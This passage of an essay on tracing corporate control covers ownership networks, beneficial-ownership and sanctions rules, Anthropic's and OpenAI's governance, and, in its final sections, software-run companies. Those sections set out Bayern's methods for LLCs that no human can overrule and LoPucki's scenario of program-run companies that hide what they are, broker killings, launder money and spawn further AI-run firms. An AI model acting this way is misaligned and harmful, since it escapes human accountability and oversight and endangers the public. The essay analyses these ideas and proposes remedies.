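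Health-Chem could have converted its preferred shares into 95 percent of Health Med's votes at any time. That would have barred Health Med from voting in Health-Chem, so the two men had good reason not to convert them. The arrangement came to court only because they fell out. Speiser argued that 9 percent of the votes was not a majority, and the judge agreed that the majority clause, read literally, did not apply. But he held that Health Med's shares in Health-Chem might still "belong" to Health-Chem in the sense the law intended, and he refused to dismiss Baker's claim.

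*In re Best Lock Corporation Shareholder Litigation* (2001), from the same court, concerned a loop of three companies. Frank E. Best, Inc. held a majority of Best Universal Lock, which held a majority of Best Lock, which by August 1997 held about 54 percent of Frank E. Best, Inc. Minority shareholders argued that none of the shares inside such a loop could vote. If so, the public controlled Best Universal Lock with about 14 percent of the shares and Best Lock with about 20 percent. Best Lock then sold 23,000 of its shares in Frank E. Best, Inc. to a company owned by Russell Best, who ran the group, and his wife. The sale broke the loop by cutting Best Lock's stake to 49.5 percent, just below a majority. The court let the shareholders pursue their claim that the sale had unlawfully taken control from them.

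A majority test of this kind stops a board from using a subsidiary's votes to re-elect itself, but it does not restrict companies that hold a quarter of each other. It would not have covered Allianz's stake in Munich Re, which was only 25 percent.

### Growing a set of controlled companies

Someone who wants to know which companies a holder controls can avoid the endless paths by keeping a list:

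1. Start with the holder.
2. Add every company in which those already on the list together hold more than half the votes.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing to add.

The list can only grow, and the number of companies is finite, so the procedure always ends, even when ownership runs in a loop. Like Chapelle and Szafarz's 2006 method, it also detects majorities that a holder assembles from several sources.

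Rungi, Morrison and Pammolli (2017), in *Global ownership and corporate control networks*, applied a procedure like this to 53.5 million companies in 208 countries. Fewer than 1 percent of parent companies had more than 100 subsidiaries, but these accounted for more than half of the sales in the data. Parents controlled 15 percent of domestic subsidiaries and 54 percent of foreign ones through other companies. About a quarter of the foreign subsidiaries looked domestic if one checked only their immediate shareholders. Another 1.3 percent belonged to investors who had sent money abroad and then back into their own country.

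For the many companies with no majority shareholder, Rungi and colleagues used the Banzhaf index, which measures how often a shareholder's vote would change the result across all possible coalitions of the others. They counted a shareholder as dominant if the index was above one half. Even so, the Toyota group had no single company at the top. Eight parent companies held minority stakes in one another, and below them were 2,239 subsidiaries in 125 countries. Toyota Motor held between 20 and 25 percent of each of the other seven, and two of those held 6.6 and 2.6 percent of Toyota Motor.

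Rungi and colleagues wanted to find the boundaries of corporate groups, so they left out any people or governments above the parent companies. The procedure would work equally well starting from a person. If it started from Carol, it would stop immediately, because her 50 percent of A is not a majority. If it started from A, it would add B and then stop, because B's 50 percent of A is not a majority either. In a closed loop, A's list would contain B and A itself, and no outsider's list would contain either company.

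### α-ICON and the British register

Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, keep the sum over all paths but shrink the long ones. Their measure, α-ICON, multiplies the contribution of a path with two links by a number α between zero and one, a path with three links by α², and so on. If W is the matrix of all direct stakes, the scores are

T = W + αW² + α²W³ + … = W(I − αW)⁻¹

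With α at zero, only direct stakes count. With α at 0.999, the value they mostly used, nearly every path counts in full, and Carol's 71 percent barely changes. The sum is now finite even in a closed loop, but it isn't meaningful, because two companies that wholly own each other would each score about 500 times full ownership.

The method picks as ultimate controller the highest-scoring holder that nobody else owns. If there is no such holder, it picks whichever other entity has the highest score. In a closed loop, it would therefore name one company as the controller of the other, and a user who looked only at the name would not learn that the chain had no end.

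They tried the method on the UK's register of People with Significant Control, which lists anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, or with the power to appoint or remove most of its board. The August 2021 data covered 4.2 million active companies. To find the loops, they removed every holder that nobody owned and every company that owned nothing, then repeated the process on what was left. After twelve rounds, only 517 companies remained. Most belonged to one of 219 pairs in which each company held shares in the other, and the largest loop had six members.

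They were surprised to find any loops, because subsidiaries are banned from holding shares in their parents. Some loops may be legal, since two companies can each hold more than a quarter of the other without either being a subsidiary. Others may be filing errors. The register gives stakes only in broad bands, such as 25 to 50 percent, so they used the midpoint of each band and scaled each company's total to 100 percent. In 25,160 companies the midpoints added up to more than 150 percent, which should be impossible.

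Polovnikov and colleagues tested α-ICON against the lists of subsidiaries that companies with shares or debt traded in the United States must publish. The test covered 1,007 British subsidiaries and their 279 parents. α-ICON ranked the correct parent first for 96.1 percent of the subsidiaries and in the top five for 99.8 percent. A measure based only on direct shareholders identified the correct parent for 38.5 percent.

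That is impressive, but they dropped 355 of the original 1,362 parent-subsidiary pairs because the register contained no path between the two, perhaps often because the names didn't match. If those count as failures, the method found the right parent about 71 percent of the time. Every correct answer in the test was also a company, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds the people behind companies.

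α-ICON also measures something closer to ownership than to control. One member of the Boparan family owns 50 to 75 percent of the British group Boparan Holdings, and another owns 25 to 50 percent. Adding up α-ICON scores across the group gives the larger holder the equivalent of 73 companies and the smaller holder 24, even though the larger holder can win every ordinary vote alone. The register also listed one man as the controller of about 1,390 companies, nearly all of them directly. Nobody makes the decisions in that many businesses, so he was more likely setting up companies for clients.

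### The global control network

The best-known study of a very large network is Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), *The network of global corporate control*. They started with 43,060 transnational corporations in the Orbis database for 2007, then searched upward through those companies' shareholders and downward through their holdings. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership links.

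They measured the economic value each holder controlled, using companies' operating revenue as the value. A holder's *network control* is the revenue of the companies it controls directly, plus what those companies control in turn. Their main example uses the majority rule, but models that leave minority holders with some control gave similar results. They also developed a correction for loops, which would otherwise have inflated the figures for the companies in them and for the shareholders above them.

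Just 737 holders, 0.6 percent of the total, had 80 percent of the control over the corporations' revenue. Revenue itself was less concentrated, with 4.4 percent of the holders and companies accounting for 80 percent of it.

The network also had a core of about 1,300 companies in which every member held shares, directly or indirectly, in every other. On average a member had ties to 20 others, and the core companies held about three quarters of one another's shares. About three quarters of the core companies were financial firms. Within the core, a group of 147 corporations, which Vitali and colleagues called an economic "super-entity", had nearly 40 percent of the control over all the transnational corporations and almost full control over itself.

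This looks like the Allianz network on a world scale. Outsiders hold the remaining quarter of the shares, so it isn't a closed loop. The core's profits eventually go to these outsiders, by the same arithmetic that gave Carol all the profits of two companies from a 1 percent stake in each. The core companies hold the votes on the other three quarters, so in practice their managers control those votes.

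### Do fund managers act together?

Many of the financial firms in such networks hold shares on behalf of savers and clients. Critics object that these firms don't invest in order to control companies, and that adding up their votes makes sense only if they vote together. Vitali and colleagues conceded that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc, but replied that its members could still exert considerable control, by voting or by talking privately to managers. They added that small groups of cross-holdings had affected competition in industries such as airlines and steel.

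Shenkar, Heemskerk and Fichtner (2017), in *The New Mandate Owners*, defend treating fund managers as powerful even though the money belongs to others. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have accumulated large positions through index funds, which buy all the shares in a market index. Shenkar and colleagues argue that these firms hold the essence of corporate power because they have the votes. This seems a good answer to the first half of the objection, but it doesn't answer the second. The 737 holders are those with the most control, and nothing in the data suggests that they could agree on anything.

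*Fragmentation of shareholder power* (2026) argues that the concentration of voting power in fund managers may be reversing, partly because managers now offer many more funds for clients with different values. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street began letting some clients direct their own votes in 2022. By December 2025, more than $3.7 trillion of the shares in BlackRock's index funds were eligible, and almost a quarter of institutional clients had taken up the offer. The three firms also plan to split the teams that decide how to vote. If these changes last, a network that treats each fund manager as a single voter will increasingly overstate the managers' power.

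### Network Power Index and Network Power Flow

Takayuki Mizuno and colleagues introduced two newer measures, in 2020 and 2023, that are meant to account for both how control flows through a network and the fact that votes have winners and losers. Both start from the idea behind the Shapley-Shubik index, that power belongs to whoever casts the deciding vote.

The *Network Power Index* comes from repeated simulation. In each run, each company's shareholders join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until the coalition passes the control threshold. The shareholder whose stake takes it past the threshold controls the company in that run. If that shareholder is itself a company, control passes to its own controller, and so on to the top. A holder's score is the fraction of runs in which it is the ultimate controller, so intermediate companies score zero.

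The *Network Power Flow* uses the same simulations but also assigns some control to the companies along the ownership path. The amount depends on the size of the stakes and falls as the path gets longer. In the earlier case of three shareholders with 40, 30 and 30 percent, each is decisive a third of the time. Suppose the 40 percent holder is a holding company wholly owned by one founder. The index would credit the founder with a third of the control and her holding company with none, while the flow measure would also credit the holding company with some.

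*Power and Control in Complex Networks* sorts measures of power into six families and places these two among the hybrids, which combine voting games with flows through a network. The index is meant to find ultimate controllers, and the flow measure to find influential intermediaries. On the British test data, Polovnikov and colleagues found that the index ranked the right parent first for about 89 percent of subsidiaries, a little below α-ICON. The index did worse when the parent was many links away. But α-ICON led because it considered only holders that nobody else owned, and its results were worse without that filter.

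Pannone, Abeltino and colleagues, who wrote that review, have since used both measures to study foreign investment. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) examines who controls two large Italian companies, the bank UniCredit and the energy company Enel. The original measures rank holders by their power over a whole network, so the paper adapts them to a single target company. The adapted index counts how often each investor is decisive for that company, and the adapted flow measure traces control from all possible controllers down to the target.

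They conclude that control over the two companies arises from a small set of financially connected intermediaries and rarely rests with the ultimate owners alone, and that small stakes can carry substantial power. They don't claim that these intermediaries conspire. They think large asset managers mainly follow financial goals and their duties to clients, and that the managers' interests overlap with those of state investment funds without much deliberate coordination.

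The finding about intermediaries follows partly from the choice of measure. The flow measure assigns some control to every company on the path between an investor and the target, whether it is an active fund manager or a shell that passes on instructions. Telling these apart requires knowing who inside each company decides how to vote, which shareholding data don't show.

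## Legal tests for control, with or without shares

Banks must establish who controls a company before opening an account for it, even when shareholding data don't make this clear. Most of the rules they follow derive from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Under these standards, a company's *beneficial owner* is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it, not another company or a trust.

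### FATF's three steps

FATF (2012) sets out a search in three steps, often called the cascade:

1. Find any natural person with a controlling ownership interest, which many countries define as a stake of about 25 percent or more.
2. If nobody has one, or if it is doubtful that this person is really in control, find anyone who exercises control by other means.
3. If the first two steps produce nobody, identify the person who holds the position of senior managing official, such as the chief executive.

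The third step produces a name for almost any company, because almost every company has someone in charge of its daily business, though that person may not control it. Naming the president would have been about right at the Pennsylvania Railroad, where managers chose their own successors. But if a company's real owner is hiding behind friends, the chief executive may be an employee who follows the owner's orders. The bank may also have given up the search too early. Its file could contain the same kind of entry in all these cases.

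The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), part of a new package of anti-money-laundering law, reduces this confusion. A bank that finds no beneficial owner must record that fact, so a failed search no longer looks like a successful one. The bank must then identify the company's senior managers as managers, a step that still assumes the company has a human manager.

### Counting indirect stakes

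European countries have differed over how to count a stake held through other companies. The European Banking Authority received a question under the EU's older directive about whether to multiply the stakes along a chain and compare the result with 25 percent, or to examine each link separately. According to Deloitte Legal, German practice required more than 50 percent at each level and did not allow multiplying.

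Under Article 52 of the 2024 regulation, which applies from July 2027, anyone with 25 percent or more of a company's shares, votes or profits is a beneficial owner. Indirect stakes are calculated by multiplying the holdings along the ownership chain, as economists do for cash-flow rights.

The regulation has a separate test for control because multiplication alone would miss the founder with a chain of three 51 percent stakes, who owns only 13.3 percent of the last company. Article 53 defines control as the possibility of exercising significant influence and imposing relevant decisions. A holder can have it through more than half of the shares or votes, or in other ways. FATF's cascade requires a check for other means of control only when the search for an owner fails or leaves doubts, whereas Article 51 requires banks and companies to check for them in every case.

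Article 54 covers chains that combine a controlling stake at one level with a smaller one at another. Suppose Dana holds 60 percent of A, which holds 30 percent of B. Multiplying the stakes gives her 18 percent of B, but she is a beneficial owner of B because she controls a company that holds more than a quarter of it. If she instead held 30 percent of A and A held 60 percent of B, she would still be a beneficial owner, because she would hold more than a quarter of the company that controls B.

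The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, uses a simpler rule. When it *blocks* a person, Americans must freeze that person's property and stop dealing with them. The block extends to any company in which blocked people together own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly, even if the company isn't on a sanctions list. In an example from OFAC, a blocked person owns 50 percent of A, and A owns 50 percent of B. Both companies are blocked, because once A reaches the threshold, its whole stake in B counts as the blocked person's.

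If A falls short of the threshold, its stake in B counts for nothing. Suppose the blocked person owns 25 percent of each of two companies, and each of those owns half of a third. The third company is not blocked, although his share of its profits is 25 percent, exactly as it was in B. The two sets of rules compare as follows:

| Holdings | Multiplied share of the last company | Beneficial owner under the EU rules? | Last company blocked if the holder is? |
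|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A, which holds 50% of B | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 25% each of A and B, which each hold 50% of C | 25% | Yes | No |
| 60% of A, which holds 30% of B | 18% | Yes | No |
| 30% of A, which holds 60% of B | 18% | Yes | No |
| 40% of A, which holds 40% of B | 16% | No | No |
| 51% at each of three levels | 13.3% | Yes | Yes |

Someone with 40 percent at both levels falls outside both sets of rules unless there is other evidence of control. Under the 1999 procedure of La Porta and colleagues, that person would normally count as the ultimate controller. But someone deciding whether to freeze a company's bank account has more reason than an economist to want a firm threshold.

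OFAC's 50 percent rule is easy to apply but is not really a test of control. It covers a company in which two blocked people own 25 percent each, even if they never vote together, but not one that a blocked person runs with a 49 percent stake. Americans may deal with the second company but not with the blocked person, so they may not sign a contract that he signs for the company.

A blocked owner therefore has a reason to sell down to just under half. The Treasury guarded against this in January 2019, when it lifted sanctions on En+, a Russian energy and aluminium group. Oleg Deripaska, the blocked billionaire behind it, had to cut his stake from about 70 percent to just under 45 percent and give up any votes above 35 percent. In March 2026 OFAC went further with guidance on sham transactions. The law firm Jenner & Block writes in *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* that companies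 must now look past legal formalities to practical and economic realities, and that the 50 percent rule is only the minimum they have to check. This makes evasion harder but brings back the uncertainty that a fixed percentage was supposed to remove.

### Ownership registers in the US, Britain and the EU

FATF strengthened its beneficial ownership requirements in March 2022, but many countries still find it hard to apply them effectively, according to the IMF's *Unmasking Control*. Many countries now have a central register to which companies report their beneficial owners.

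The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent or had "substantial control", a term that automatically included senior officers. The reports went into a register kept by FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, and were never open to the public. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, and these were most of the companies the law was meant to cover. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report.

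Anyone can search Britain's register of People with Significant Control for free. For years Companies House, the agency that keeps it, published what companies filed without checking who the people were. In November 2025 it began requiring new directors and controllers to verify their identity, and gave existing ones about a year to comply. Verification should remove invented people from the register, but it won't reveal when a real person is standing in for someone else.

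The EU told its members in 2018 to open their registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck this down for violating the rights to privacy and data protection, according to Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026). The 2024 package gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and campaigners who work on financial crime, and member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. Tracing thousands of European companies, as Croci and colleagues did, may therefore be harder for researchers than it was before the ruling.

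### Control without shares

A *nominee* is someone who holds shares or a board seat in his own name but has agreed to follow another person's instructions. An investigator who traces the shares will reach the nominee and may stop there, because he is a natural person, may own 100 percent, and looks like any other owner in the shareholding data. Evidence of the arrangement usually comes from a private agreement, a power of attorney or a pattern of payments. FATF now wants nominees to disclose their status and whom they act for, although the people with the most to hide are the least likely to comply.

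Contracts can carry control on a much larger scale. China restricts foreign ownership of internet companies, so many of them have used a structure called a *variable interest entity* to raise money abroad. Foreign investors buy shares in a parent company, often in the Cayman Islands. The parent owns a Chinese subsidiary, but the business and its licences belong to a separate Chinese company whose shares are held by the founders or other Chinese citizens. The subsidiary and those shareholders then sign several contracts:

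- The shareholders give the subsidiary the right to cast their votes.
- They grant it an option to buy their shares, in case the law ever allows that.
- They pledge the shares to it as security.
- The operating company pays it fees for services, which moves the profits to the parent.

Tracing the operating company's shares leads to the founders, while tracing the contracts leads to the Cayman parent. This usually matters little, because the founders run the parent too. But control by contract depends on the other side's willingness to keep to the contracts and on the courts that would enforce them. This mattered greatly to Yahoo, which owned about 43 percent of the Chinese company Alibaba. In 2011 Yahoo disclosed that Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, now belonged to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Alibaba had at first kept control of Alipay by contract, but its management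 then ended the contracts, saying that China's central bank would not otherwise license the service. Yahoo and Alibaba later agreed on compensation, but Alipay did not return to Alibaba.

A veto lets its holder block a decision but not make one. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, it acquired all the ordinary shares, and the US government received a single "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Any of the scoring methods for ownership chains would assign Nippon Steel complete control. That is right for most purposes, but not for determining who decides where US Steel has its headquarters. The EU regulation counts relevant veto rights as a means of control but does not say how many decisions a veto must cover to count.

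Lenders can have control that takes effect only if the borrower defaults. A loan agreement may forbid a company to sell assets or borrow more without permission, and the owner may have pledged the company's shares as security. As long as the owner keeps up the payments, the lender has no say in who sits on the board. In May 2024 the Chinese group Suning failed to repay a loan of roughly €395 million secured on the Italian football club Inter Milan, and the lender, the American investment firm Oaktree, took over the club. A share register from the month before would have shown Suning as the owner. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* includes people who finance a company among those who may control it without owning it.

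The clearest form of control without ownership is the right to appoint and remove directors. Means defined control by this power, which people usually get through shares. But a company's charter can give it to anyone, including someone with no claim on the profits. The British register and the EU regulation both count power over most of the board seats as control, whatever the holder owns.

### Foundations and purpose trusts

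Some ownership chains end at a foundation, a legal person that has assets and a purpose but no shareholders, and that nobody can own. A foundation can apparently exercise control as forcefully as a family can. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, for example, controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk through a holding company with about 28 percent of the capital and 77 percent of the votes. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about the board's membership. The foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company.

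In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A *purpose trust* has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so the trust document or the law has to give someone else the power to enforce the trust. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares, 2 percent of the total, to a purpose trust. It gave the other 98 percent, which had no votes, to a non-profit organisation.

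Anti-money-laundering law counts everyone with a role in a trust as a beneficial owner: the founder, the trustees, the beneficiaries and any *protector*, a person appointed to watch over the trustees. EU law treats foundations in a similar way. A search for beneficial owners therefore always leads to named people, but it may well produce ten names without showing which of those people make the decisions.

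One can go further by tracing appointments as one would trace shares, asking who chooses the trustees and who chooses those people. Sometimes this leads to a founder who kept the right to replace the trustees. Often the trustees choose their own successors, so the trace leads back to them. They are still bound by the trust's purpose, but this constrains them in practice only if someone has the right to enforce it and is willing to do so.

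### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 with five classes of shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, describes them:

- Class A, the shares sold to the public, has one vote per share and a claim on profits.
- Class N has the same claim on profits but normally no votes. Its holders are mainly business partners.
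- Class F is a single share held by a company that the seven co-founders set up. It has 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally and no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It also has no claim on profits.
- Class E goes to employees other than the founders. It has votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits.

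The trust is a purpose trust whose trustees Anthropic describes as financially disinterested. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats requires an additional approval, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus. The founders' 50.1 percent is enough to fill the three seats that the trust does not.

It would be a mistake to compare the founders' 50.1 percent with the trust's four seats out of seven and ask which is larger. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the two powers apply to different votes. Who controls Anthropic depends on the decision:

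| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Electing and removing four directors | The trust |
| Electing the other three, and most shareholder resolutions | The founders |
| Choosing new trustees | The existing trustees, by majority |
| Setting strategy and running the business | The board and the executives |
| Selling the company in a merger | Normally the board and the shareholders together |

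The last row follows from Delaware's general rule that both the board and the shareholders must approve a merger. The founders and the directors elected by the trust could each block a sale that the other side wanted, so neither side controls that decision.

The methods for finding an ultimate controller give different results for Anthropic. Under Nasdaq's rules, it is a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, as Reuters explains in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The 1999 procedure goes by votes, so it would start with the founders' company. If the seven founders have an equal say in that company, each has 14.3 percent. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Treating a family as one person gives them 28.6 percent, which is above the 20 percent threshold. The procedure would therefore name the Amodei family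 as Anthropic's ultimate controller, even though the other five founders could outvote them at any time. Under the EU's tests, both the trust and the founders would probably count as controllers, which is more accurate than naming only one.

The founders also have to agree among themselves. If most of them cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Outside shareholders could then decide the result. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders together own about a tenth of the company's stock, and they could give nearly all of it away and still keep the 50.1 percent.

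Class F, the founders' share, disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date. The Class A holders will then elect the three directors that the founders now choose, and the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, which make it slower to replace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while their share lasts and that the trust will run it afterwards. That seems a fair reading of the documents, though the founders would still have influence as executives and colleagues without the share.

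Tracing control above the trust leads to its trustees. Zinner reports that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees after notifying the board's nominating committee. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to object before an appointment, but not a veto. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar quoted there, called the reliance on a handful of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

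The trust's power has limits that a count of board seats doesn't show. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, so a trustee who disliked a decision about Claude would have to persuade the directors or help replace them. The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) pointed out that in early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. At that time, the trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie.

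Amazon and Google are in the opposite position from the trust, with a large claim on the profits but no ordinary vote. Zinner puts their stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the stock, all of it in Class N. Google has some leverage by contract, since it can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

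### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a simpler formal structure. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the commercial company but can appoint and remove all its directors. Stokel-Walker adds that a safety committee inside the foundation can halt the release of an AI model. No separate group of founders elects any directors, so tracing control through votes or appointments leads to the foundation for nearly every decision.

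The foundation has no owner, and many of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, who worries that the prospect of profits could influence the directors. OpenAI has taken some steps against this, such as having Zico Kolter, the chair of the safety committee, sit only on the foundation's board.

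A right of appointment may give little control in a crisis, as an earlier OpenAI board, also part of a non-profit, found in 2023. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and four days later the company announced that he was coming back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

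## Companies with no human owner or manager

A foundation such as OpenAI's has no owner, but people sit on its board. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that American law already permits a company that has no owner and is run entirely by software. He first described how to set one up in 2014.

The argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of company whose owners are called members. Ordinary corporations are less suitable because Delaware, for example, requires every director to be a human being. An LLC depends much more on its *operating agreement*, a private contract that sets out how the company makes decisions and that members can write almost as they please.

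### How the last human leaves

In the basic version, a founder takes four steps:

1. She sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has it adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system decides.
3. She transfers to the LLC any equipment the software runs on and any rights she has in the software.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

Only the founder's withdrawal from the LLC is controversial. After she leaves, the law still doesn't have to recognise the software as a person, because it recognises the LLC, which can own property, sign contracts and sue. The operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software needn't be more sophisticated than a program that brokers cloud storage, but it would need a way to hire a lawyer, since a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could arrange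 this before leaving. The state could still regulate the LLC or ask a court to dissolve it, but nobody inside the company could overrule the software.

Another version gets around any rule that an LLC must have a member. The founder creates two LLCs, gives each an operating agreement that leaves decisions to software, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Delaware's limits on circular voting apply to corporations, and LLC statutes typically have no equivalent. Such limits would hardly matter anyway, because the software stays in control even if neither LLC votes.

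The founder could also keep human members and make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members. Any new decision needs the agreement of 990 of them, but 20 have been paid extra to always vote no, so none can pass. Tracing ownership would lead to 1,000 real people. If they held equal votes, each would have 0.1 percent, and the standard methods would classify the company as widely held, like the Pennsylvania Railroad. Unlike these members, however, the railroad's shareholders could have removed the managers if enough of them had voted to do so.

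A founder who stays on as the only member can by default rewrite the operating agreement whenever she likes and take the company's money, even if she lets software make every decision.

### Would a court allow it?

Bayern's main critic, Matthew Scherer, argues that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". It also refers to a manager as "him or her", which Scherer takes as a sign that legislators expected people to be in control.

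Bayern replies that a definition does not override the rules that follow it. New York's dissolution rules allow an LLC to continue without members in some circumstances, and companies have managed other companies there for decades, regardless of the pronouns in the statute. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default time limit for finding one.

Many states limit how long an LLC can exist without members. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which Florida, Washington and Wyoming based their statutes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change, and the model law's official commentary supports that reading. After an LLC dissolves, winding up its affairs can take years, during which it can still own property and go to court.

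Scherer thinks judges would reject a company with no human owner or manager as absurd. Bayern questions what remedy they would order. Suppose a robot uses its LLC to buy a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot lives there and sue. It is hard to say how the robot has wronged them, or why the seller should get the house back. A busy online service run by such a company might have completed millions of transactions before anyone complained. The founder also needs only one favourable state, because other states normally govern a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed.

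Bayern seems right that the definitions don't settle the matter. But the statutes that allow LLCs without members were mostly meant for other situations, such as "shelf" companies, which someone forms in advance and keeps until a buyer needs one. Bayern concedes that these differ from a business that software runs indefinitely, and cites no case in which a court has upheld such a business. The house example also favors Bayern's argument because nobody lost anything; a judge might be less lenient if the robot had defrauded the seller. The version with powerless members looks safer in court because it breaks no rule requiring members.

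Much of this might never reach a court. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would first have to discover that an LLC had no human members. Its promoter could also invent a human member.

### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that Bayern's method works but considers it dangerous. A program that controls a company can use the company's identity to trade, build up money and hide that it is a program. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime, because a program can't be arrested and doesn't fear punishment. Such a company might match paid killers with customers and launder its fees through layers of shell companies. It could also form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

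LoPucki doubts that any one government could stop software from controlling companies. American states compete for incorporation fees, and companies can easily move between states or countries. A state that banned control by software would therefore mostly lose business. It would also struggle to enforce the ban, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they create.

The prediction about crime is based on reasoning about incentives, not on actual cases, and human criminals can already hide behind anonymous companies. But the point about enforcement still holds in the United States, now that the Treasury has exempted domestic companies from the federal ownership register.

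Bayern answers that people have long misused ordinary LLCs, for instance to hide who owns expensive property, yet nobody concludes that LLCs are legally impossible. This is a fair answer to Scherer, but it doesn't address LoPucki's question of whether the law should allow these companies, which Bayern's essay deliberately leaves aside.

### Four ways to involve AI in a company

Andres Knobel, who studies beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against tax abuse and financial secrecy, distinguishes four cases:

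- A person registers and controls a company but uses AI to create a false identity for the paperwork.
- A person controls a set of companies, but AI chooses their names and countries and registers them.
- A person registers a company and lets only AI control it.
- AI both registers the company and controls it.

A false identity hides a company's controller much as a nominee does, except that investigators may search for someone who never existed. Automatic registration resembles the existing trade in shelf companies. Both make tracing harder, but a human still controls the company.

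Knobel cares more about who makes the decisions than about whether the ownership chain is empty. Suppose John sets up company A, A sets up company B, and John then transfers his shares in A to B, leaving no human in the chain. (Britain would treat the transfer as void.) John probably still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the main decisions, so he is the beneficial owner. Bayern's pair of LLCs would look the same on paper. A tracer who finds such a loop should check who operates the accounts before concluding that no human is in control.

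Automation alone does not remove the human controller. If someone programs a company to buy gold below one price and sell it above another, she has made the decisions in advance. Knobel compares her to a person who sets up a trust and leaves instructions for running it. The controller is harder to identify when the system makes choices that even its developers can't predict or control. A founder with no technical knowledge who pays for such a system may have no real influence over the company, but the law could still name her as beneficial owner because she owns the company. If she had only told an AI agent to make money, and the agent formed a company by itself, she might not own it.

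### Counting everyone who benefits

Knobel's first remedy is to count anyone who benefits from an AI-controlled company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia's definition already includes benefits such as the right to dividends. Registries would need to know about a company's assets, bank accounts and payments as well as its shareholders. The people who benefit could also be liable for harm the company causes, which would give them a reason to supervise it.

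A broad benefit test would work well for the person who told an agent to make money, provided that the money reaches her. It would work less well for some of Bayern's examples, such as an organisation with no members whose software awards grants to people who produce a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The winners would be beneficial owners under the test, although they have no say in what the organisation does and may never have heard of each other. A company that reinvested everything it earned might have no human beneficiary. The test identifies who gains from a company, which is useful for tax and liability, but the person who gains may not control anything.

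### Requiring at least one human

Knobel's other remedy, in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), is to require every company to have at least one verified human whom the law could hold liable if nobody else was responsible. Officials would check this when the company was formed and again whenever its ownership changed. Without the later check, an AI agent could buy a shelf company that a human had already registered. The same rule would break up loops of companies that own each other.

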